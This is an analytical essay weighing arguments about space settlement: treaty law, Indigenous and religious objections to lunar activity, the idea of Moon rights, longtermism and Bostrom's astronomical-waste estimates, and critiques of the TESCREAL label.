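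Two errors about the Outer Space Treaty have confused this debate. York's *Mary-Jane Rubenstein, Astrotopia* says that the United States, China and Russia refused to ratify it, but all three are parties to it, as Rubenstein told Paris Marx in a podcast interview, *The Dangerous Religion of the Corporate Space Race*. The treaty they declined to ratify is the later Moon Treaty, which calls lunar resources "the common heritage of mankind" and requires countries that extract them to share the benefits. Rubenstein herself writes that the Outer Space Treaty fails to mention individuals or corporations, but Article VI covers "non-governmental entities". The treaty does lack rules for mining.

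There are options between the Moon Treaty and a free-for-all. Dreier (2025), a Planetary Society podcast, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Rebecca Lowe, who would allow property rights on the Moon but draws on Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax the value of land. The aim is to give developers a reason to invest while keeping access fair. There is still time to debate such proposals, since nobody has a working mine on the Moon. Artemis II flew around the Moon as recently as April, and NASA plans its next crewed landing for Artemis IV in early 2028, according to CARE's *Artemis* (2026), an article from a British Christian charity.

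The commons argument is also hard to reconcile with Rubenstein's wish to leave the Moon alone. The Moon Treaty requires its members not to upset the balance of the lunar environment, but it also provides for regulated mining with shared benefits. Such mining would satisfy a poor country that wants its share, but not somebody who thinks the Moon is sacred.

### Peoples for whom the sky is inhabited

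For the Bawaka, what Westerners call outer space is Sky Country. They believe their dead travel there along a River of Stars and still influence the living, and they worry that mining and debris will disturb the dead. Whittington answers that such beliefs may be sincere but have no support in science or international law. Skran asks why animist or pantheist views, which he says less than 10 per cent of the world's population holds, should control the future when billions of Christians, Muslims, Hindus and atheists think otherwise.

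That would be a strong objection to a veto, but Rubenstein usually asks for less. On Sacred & Profane she said that the Bawaka's teaching does not rule out visiting space, as long as people go as they would to somebody else's home. She told Nautilus that it is like taking off your shoes when your host asks you to. A guest can do that without sharing the host's beliefs. But the Bawaka are not the only people with a claim to the Moon, and others may not want to do as the Bawaka ask.

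*The Other Side of the Gateway* (Rubenstein, 2025), a lecture Rubenstein gave at Harvard in October 2024, describes the best test case, which is a real one. In 1999 NASA deliberately crashed a probe into the Moon with some of the ashes of the planetary geologist Eugene Shoemaker on board. The Navajo Nation regards the Moon as sacred, and its president objected. NASA sent a delegation to meet the community in Arizona and promised to consult the Navajo in future. In December 2023 a later president, Buu Nygren, learned that a private lander, Peregrine, would carry more human remains, including some of the *Star Trek* creator Gene Roddenberry's. He asked NASA to delay the launch.

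NASA replied that it had no control over commercial payloads, although it had paid $108 million towards developing the lander. Charles Chafer runs Celestis, one of the two companies selling the burials. He said that the Navajo were in effect asking to own the Moon "for the purpose of their sacraments". Rubenstein replies that scattering ashes is a ritual too, so Celestis was not keeping religion out of space. The Space Review reported that Peregrine leaked propellant, never reached the Moon and burned up on its return.

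Alvin Harvey, a Navajo scholar of astronautics, says the objection was about the right to be consulted, not about imposing Navajo beliefs. On that ground the Navajo were right, because NASA broke a promise. But consultation is only a courtesy if it can't change the outcome, and if it can, Skran's question still has to be answered. Rubenstein does not explain what should happen when the people consulted say no. Justin Ahasteen, a Navajo official, offered a way around the problem by asking for the Moon to get the same protection as the Grand Canyon, which people of any religion or none could support.

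### Do rocks have rights?

Rubenstein goes furthest when she suggests that the Moon may have rights. She borrows the argument from Alice Gorman, an Australian space archaeologist who co-wrote a Declaration of the Rights of the Moon. Gorman thinks that the two main features of a person are memory and agency. The Moon has memory, because its craters and lava fields preserve its past, and agency, because it raises the tides and steadies the Earth's axis. Rubenstein adds an example that her own editor called a stretch. Armstrong and Aldrin had trouble planting their flag because they found hard rock under a layer of dust. They took several minutes to get the pole to stand, and then knocked it over when they took off.

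Zubrin, whom the book names as an opponent, replied in *A Declaration of Decadence* (Quillette, 2023). He quotes a passage in which Rubenstein wonders whether the Moon's dust, which irritated the astronauts' lungs, expresses "a geologic desire" that humans stay at home. He asks why a Moon clever enough to prepare this defence billions of years in advance would have settled so close to Earth. He adds that if rocks have rights, erosion must be a crime.

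The claim about desire deserves the mockery. Memory and agency are poor grounds for personhood because, in Gorman's sense, a gravel path that keeps footprints and makes people trip has both. Gorman also points out that American law treats ExxonMobil as a person. This shows that a legislature could give the Moon legal standing, but not that the Moon is owed it. Even some supporters of the declaration dislike the language of personhood. One recalls, in a post for the Australian Earth Laws Alliance, asking for "moon-rights, not person rights".

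Zubrin also makes a more serious argument, that human rights rest on the special worth of human beings, so anyone who denies that humans are worth infinitely more than rocks has no reason to protect the weak from the strong. This doesn't follow, because a person can think that every human being has rights that nobody may violate and also think it wrong to blow up a Martian canyon for fun. But Rubenstein does attack the idea that humans matter most. If a settler needed water and the only ice nearby had rights, Rubenstein would need that idea, or something very like it, to justify letting the settler use the ice.

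Rubenstein has a better argument, which doesn't depend on personhood. She quotes the philosopher Holmes Rolston III, who holds that some natural formations deserve respect for their beauty, their history or what they have created. One of his examples is Valles Marineris, a Martian canyon long enough to stretch across the United States and four times as deep as the Grand Canyon. Harris, who accepts more of the book than most reviewers, picks out this example and Uluru, the sandstone formation that early European settlers in Australia treated as an inert resource. There is also a scientific reason for care. Rubenstein told Nautilus that Musk's idea of warming Mars with nuclear weapons would destroy an archaeological site before anybody had studied it.

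It would also assume that Mars is dead, which nobody has established. Carl Sagan thought that if Mars has even microbes, it belongs to them and we should leave it alone. Zubrin thinks human interests easily outweigh those of microbes. Rubenstein told Nautilus that she doesn't think she belongs with those who say humans have no right to do anything to Mars. In the book, she draws a fairly modest conclusion from the rights of rocks: we should slow down and consider that "there are some things that can't be property" (p. 151, quoted by York).

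### What she would do instead

Rubenstein's programme varies with the occasion. In a passage from the book that Newell quotes, Rubenstein calls for Black and Indigenous voices at the centre of planning, strict national and international regulation, no pollution of other planets and no extraction of resources. But Rubenstein also told Nautilus about Daniel Capper, a Buddhist space ecologist who has worked with American Buddhists on a proposal to put the most beautiful or important parts of the Moon off limits and allow mining elsewhere. Zoning mining in this way seems much more likely to win agreement than banning it, and it fits Ahasteen's comparison with the Grand Canyon.

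In the 2026 interview she wanted control returned to the United Nations and its space committee. She writes in *Who owns the heavens?* that the committee has no judicial power. The big space powers would therefore have to grant it new authority. Failing that, she would repeal the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that largely stops NASA from working with China. She argued that people in an industry that talks of sending a million settlers to Mars should be able to imagine the United States talking to China. Congress has been moving the other way, with a bill in July 2025 to make the amendment permanent.

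Rubenstein also recommends fiction as a remedy for what she calls a failure of imagination. When she asks her students whether they would rather live in one of Bezos's habitats with all the devices they like or stay on Earth with less, almost all of them reluctantly choose the habitat, because they can't picture people giving up their things. She suggests reading Ursula Le Guin, Octavia Butler and N. K. Jemisin, who start from values such as mutual care and work out what kind of society would follow. She also draws on Afrofuturism for its idea that people of African descent "already know how to survive the apocalypse".

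York, who likes the book, says that it "raises many questions yet provides few answers", which is fair. Novels can change what readers want, but a regulator can't use them to work out how to divide up an ice deposit. Skran, who is harsher, says that Rubenstein offers only a diffuse vision of people making art and finding new meanings, and that giving up modern technology would lower living standards and kill millions.

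His charge works better against her views on consumption than against her views on space. Nobody depends on lunar ore today, so leaving it in the ground would make nobody poorer than they are now. It would mean giving up future benefits, such as the helium-3 for fusion power and the orbiting solar stations that Whittington hopes for. Rubenstein doubts that much of the metal would ever reach Earth, because transport would cost too much and a large supply of asteroid nickel would ruin the market for it. If she is right, mining would bring in less wealth than promised, so there would also be less for rich countries to share, which she accuses them of refusing to do.

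Rubenstein's most quoted alternative is pantheism, the view that the universe itself is divine, and she offers it partly as a joke. When a group of astronomers wrote a paper calling for anticolonial exploration, Zubrin accused them of "ancient pantheistic mysticism". Rubenstein answers in the book that "maybe ancient pantheistic mysticism is exactly what we need" (p. 181, quoted by York). Skran suspects that she doesn't believe in pantheism and is using it to attack Musk and Bezos. She told Nautilus that she was being cheeky and didn't want everybody to become pantheists, though she had already written a sympathetic book on the subject. Her considered position, in the 2021 essay, is that nobody has to decide whether mountains are people or water is alive, and that we need only ask "how we'd act toward them if they were". This is an attractive habit of mind but too strong as a rule, because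 it would count against a gravel pit in Connecticut as much as a mine on the Moon.

### Deudney's political case

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes space settlement without appealing to religion, arguing that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. The rockets that carry people into space developed from the same technology as nuclear missiles, and anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settlements on different worlds would diverge politically, and in time biologically, with no common government to keep the peace. He would concentrate instead on arms control and on uses of space that help Earth.

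This challenges Musk's backup plan more directly than anything in *Astrotopia*, because a second planet would do little to protect humanity if it became a second armed power. Skran rejects both books but considers Deudney's scholarship deeper. The worst dangers Deudney describes depend on large, independent settlements that may be centuries away, whereas Rubenstein's concerns about labour, debris and ownership apply even to a single mine or a crowded orbit. Like Deudney, Rubenstein would for now rather spend the money on weather tracking, disaster relief and environmental protection.

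## Longtermism and the promise of a vast human future in space

Rubenstein would rather spend the money on people who are alive now. Longtermists answer that nearly everybody who will ever live has yet to be born, and that those people count too. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends a strong form of this view, in which the most important feature of our actions is often their effect on the far future.

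Longtermists start from the idea that it doesn't matter morally when something happens. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that economists commonly discount future income, but most philosophers refuse to discount well-being in the same way. Longtermists then consider how many people could live in the future. William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a civilisation confined to Earth could last for hundreds of millions of years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, even 100 million years would bring more than a million future people for each person now alive. If people spread to other stars, which will shine for trillions of years, there could be far more.

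The last step is that we can reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If extinction would prevent a trillion lives, then making it less likely by one chance in a million saves a million lives on average.

### Bostrom's sum

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds, then more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives are never lived for every second of delay.

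After this cautious version, he gives a bolder one in which the people are computer simulations. Machines built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though his argument seems to favour getting into space as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and raising the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to cut existential risk by one point. By this reasoning, it hardly matters whether the first Martian city opens in 2050 or 3050, unless the city makes extinction less likely.

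Bostrom finds a stronger case for hurrying if we have duties only to people who exist or will exist, and nobody loses by never being born. On this view, the six billion people alive in 2003 would each lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction, which he calls a large disaster but one comparable to poverty and disease. But if medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they would have reason to want it soon. This hope of personal rescue from death is closer to a salvation myth than anything in his main argument.

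### Billions now and trillions later

In the interview with Robinson, Rubenstein called it "a terrible position" to put "a trillion hypothetical beings" ahead of a few billion actual ones. She objected that doing so would give space entrepreneurs money that could pay for clean water, health care or a basic income. A trillion is the number of people Bezos imagines living in the solar system. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, more potential lives than that are lost for every tenth of a second that space colonisation is delayed.

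Rubenstein's objection is fair when applied to the strictest version of longtermism. Bostrom says standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on ensuring that colonisation eventually happens. *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes a calculation in Bostrom's style in which cutting existential risk by "a billionth of a billionth of one per cent" is worth many times more than a billion present-day lives, and so more than anything a malaria charity could achieve.

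The reasoning can also distort how people value one another in the present. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), cites a 2013 thesis in which Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for the long-term future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note saying that he did not think such lives were intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first, but Crary points out that he did not withdraw the reasoning.

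In practice, longtermists mostly don't behave as the sum suggests. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, and the writer Ozy Brennan says in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that large funders in that movement split their money between present and future people. Brennan compares them to apple pickers who take the easy fruit from every tree instead of stripping the one with the most apples. Healthy and educated people are also better able to handle whatever comes next. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, similarly says in a passage quoted by Crary that helping people out of poverty is as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else.

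Brennan also notes that climate change will mostly harm people who do not exist yet. Rubenstein wants people to look after Earth instead of giving up on it, so she can't dismiss future people as hypothetical without weakening her own case. Her objection has to be that large numbers of future people should not override the claims of living people.

Longtermists have no agreed answer to that. They call the extreme cases "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify almost anything, and Brennan says they treat these cases as paradoxes to solve. Many speak of "getting off the crazy train" before the argument reaches an atrocity, but Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop. Greaves and Tarsney concede in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument supports only a rather minimal form of the view. So longtermism in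 practice need not neglect the present, but its supporters have not fully explained how they justify avoiding that.

Musk is a poor test of longtermism. In 2025 he boasted of "feeding USAID", the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper", and Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* suggested that longtermist ideas might help explain his attitude. They might, but the longtermist calculation gives a reason to cut aid only if the money goes towards reducing the risk of extinction. USAID also worked against epidemics, which longtermists particularly fear.

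### Future people and saved souls

Rubenstein told Robinson that European conquerors could excuse enslaving people by saying they were saving those people's souls for eternity. She called this "the Christian version of longtermism". She argued that both doctrines promise something so good that it excuses unsavoury means. She said "absolutely" when Robinson asked whether Stalinism belonged in the same category.

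Longtermism does resemble a religious promise of salvation. In both, a vast future reward outweighs any suffering now, and nobody alive can check whether it arrives. The philosophers' own term, Pascal's mugging, alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to bet on God.

But the conquerors claimed that the enslaved person would benefit, whereas longtermists would ask living people to give something up for strangers. The longtermist request is more candid but also harsher, because the people who make the sacrifice get nothing in return. Enslaving somebody is also different from declining to pay for a well. For the comparison to hold, Rubenstein would have to show that longtermists think the future justifies harming people, not only failing to help them.

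Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, believes this does follow. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it? *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* calls longtermism "akin to a secular religion" that worships future value. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting this way, and adds that anybody who concludes that a genocide would save humanity is much more likely to be mistaken than right. As for religion, atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

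Brennan's reply clears most longtermists of planning atrocities, but it does not answer Rubenstein's historical point. Many Christians also thought conquest was wrong. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades arguing from Christian premises against enslaving Indigenous Americans, but the conquerors continued. Her comparison depends on how powerful people use a doctrine, whatever its more careful thinkers intended. She told Robinson that such a vision "always has the ideological upper hand", because anyone who opposes it seems to oppose the future of humanity.

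### Does the argument lead to Mars?

In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's book to his followers as "a close match for my philosophy", as both Crary and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* note. Their views do partly match. Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, quotes MacAskill making a "moral case for space settlement". Tabas also quotes Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), as saying that humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of inhabited places kept growing and a catastrophe in one did not make catastrophes in the others more likely.

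Suppose each world has a 10 per cent chance of disaster every century. People confined to one world would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If they add a world every century, and resettle any they lose, the chance of losing every world at once falls tenfold with each new world. They would then have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

The calculation fails if the disasters are linked. According to Crary, longtermists consider hostile AI and engineered pathogens the most likely causes of extinction. A flight of several months would give Mars some protection against a pathogen, since most infections would become apparent on the way, but much less against hostile AI, which could reach the planet by radio.

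A city on Mars would also probably come too late for the dangers that longtermists fear most. Brennan says that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it long before 2100. Musk himself estimates that his city would need at least 40 years from the first departure, and nobody has left yet. Slower dangers, such as the eventual expansion of the Sun, do not make settling Mars urgent.

Longtermists have also considered cheaper options. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, accepts that spending a few billion dollars to reduce existential risk is reasonable, but questions whether a Martian settlement is the best use of the money, since people could build refuges on Earth. Even at Musk's target of $200,000 a passenger, moving a million people would cost $200 billion. Some effective altruists have called a Mars colony an inefficient refuge, many times more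 expensive than one on Earth and not much safer. One suggested a self-sustaining colony in Antarctica instead, where the air is breathable.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that staying on Earth would be safer than moving to Musk's Mars base, even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way. The impact would probably kill most people on Earth, but everyone on Mars would die once the supply ships stopped. Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We’re Not Colonizing Mars* makes the same case and lists low gravity, high radiation, no air and poisonous soil as obstacles. It calls Musk's goal of a million people on Mars by 2050 "pure fantasy".

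In *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review of Becker, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) objects that Becker judges a future colony by its first, dependent stage. He compares this to an engineer in ancient Uruk who knew only stone wheels and might have thought carts were impossible in places without that stone. Ćirković says that settlers will need supplies at first, and that the sooner they start, the sooner they can do without them. He also thinks it contradictory to say that people will never leave Earth and then complain that the attempt will drain resources.

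The last charge is wrong, because people can waste a great deal of money on something impossible. His point about the stages of a colony is better because it answers Becker's asteroid example, which assumes a base that still needs supplies, but it does not show that a colony would be a better refuge than a bunker. Becker's list of obstacles makes independence look much further off than Musk's dates suggest, though it doesn't prove that independence will never come.

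### What sort of lives?

Supporters of space settlement need not be longtermists. Skran supports settlement but agrees with Rubenstein in rejecting the longtermist argument. He thinks it is wrong to weigh real suffering against "the purely speculative lives of future people". He adds that the same calculation could just as easily count against settlement, since early settlers might live short and painful lives, and there might be enough of them for their suffering to outweigh the benefits.

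Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster could presumably make its members reasonably comfortable. That may be true of the distant future, but it gives little reason to think that the first few generations on Mars would live comfortably.

Brad Tabas also focuses on quality of life, and does not oppose every reason for leaving Earth. He objects to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. MacAskill writes that this conclusion "is not quite so repugnant as it first seems". Tabas goes too far when he says that the case for expansion would hold even if future people lived "the worst lives imaginable". In a utilitarian sum, a life of misery counts as a loss, so adding more such lives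 would make the total worse.

His evidence about bodies is more useful. After the astronaut Scott Kelly spent a year on the International Space Station, NASA compared him with his identical twin, Mark. Christopher Mason, a scientist who studied Kelly, concluded that people would need protections engineered into their bodies to survive even the voyage to Mars. Some futurists would go further and replace the body with a machine.

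Bostrom's larger estimate exceeds his biological one by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so nearly all of the lives in it are simulations. A reader who doubts that a simulation can have a life worth living must reject almost all of that estimate, although ten trillion biological lives a second would remain. Tabas also notes that Musk speaks of "the light of consciousness" colonising Mars. Musk used the phrase in 2021, and it has become more ambiguous since SpaceX took over his AI company, because conscious machines could colonise Mars while humans stayed on Earth.

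Tabas wants advocates of expansion to show what kind of life it would offer a finite number of mortal people. O'Neill came closer to this than Bostrom, because he described the homes, sunlight and standard of living he had in mind.

### TESCREAL and the politics of longtermism

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group longtermism with six related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to enhanced humans, posthuman minds, superhuman AI and expansion through the universe. Rationalism here means a community devoted to better reasoning. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that their values come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say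 that developers use words such as "safety" to avoid accountability while building systems that harm marginalised people.

They therefore start their history with attempts to breed better humans, while Rubenstein starts hers with Canaan and the conquest of the Americas. Both histories could be true, since a movement can have more than one source. In Tribune's interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres said that longtermists adopted parts of modern cosmism, whose adherents want to re-engineer the universe. The interviewer thought this sounded like manifest destiny, and Torres pointed to Trump's use of the phrase. This resemblance is not evidence that longtermists got their ideas from the American frontier.

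Brennan objects mainly that the label groups together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, expects advanced AI to kill everybody and wants research paused indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Torres and Gebru apply the label to both men. Brennan grants that the two share premises that an outsider would find strange, including the idea that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, but Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections. The label helps identify shared premises but doesn't help predict what anyone will do. It groups Musk with effective altruists who think that a Mars colony is a waste of money.

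Crary, who cites Torres and thanks them for their correspondence, is more interested in who benefits from longtermism. She argues that longtermists think about welfare too abstractly to see injustices with a particular history, and that they don't challenge the economic system that made their donors rich, which lets those donors see themselves as saviours of the world rather than part of the problem. Her main example is climate change. Ord writes that 13 degrees of warming would be a calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees. Crary finds it appalling to rank a danger lower because it would leave survivors.

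Brennan thinks longtermism could make climate change a higher priority, because Ord estimates that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. On that estimate, somebody who cared enough about future generations might consider grounding every aeroplane. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI and pandemics are more dangerous. That is a disagreement about facts, which weakens Crary's claim that the moral theory is to blame.

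Rubenstein's argument about power does not depend on the arithmetic. Rich donors can decide what counts as good for humanity and spend accordingly, with very little public control. She similarly told Nautilus that she was not sure that "all of humanity has asked Elon Musk to save them". Ćirković would answer that future people have no voice in present decisions either. That is a reason for governments to take future people into account, but it does not give Musk special authority to speak for them.
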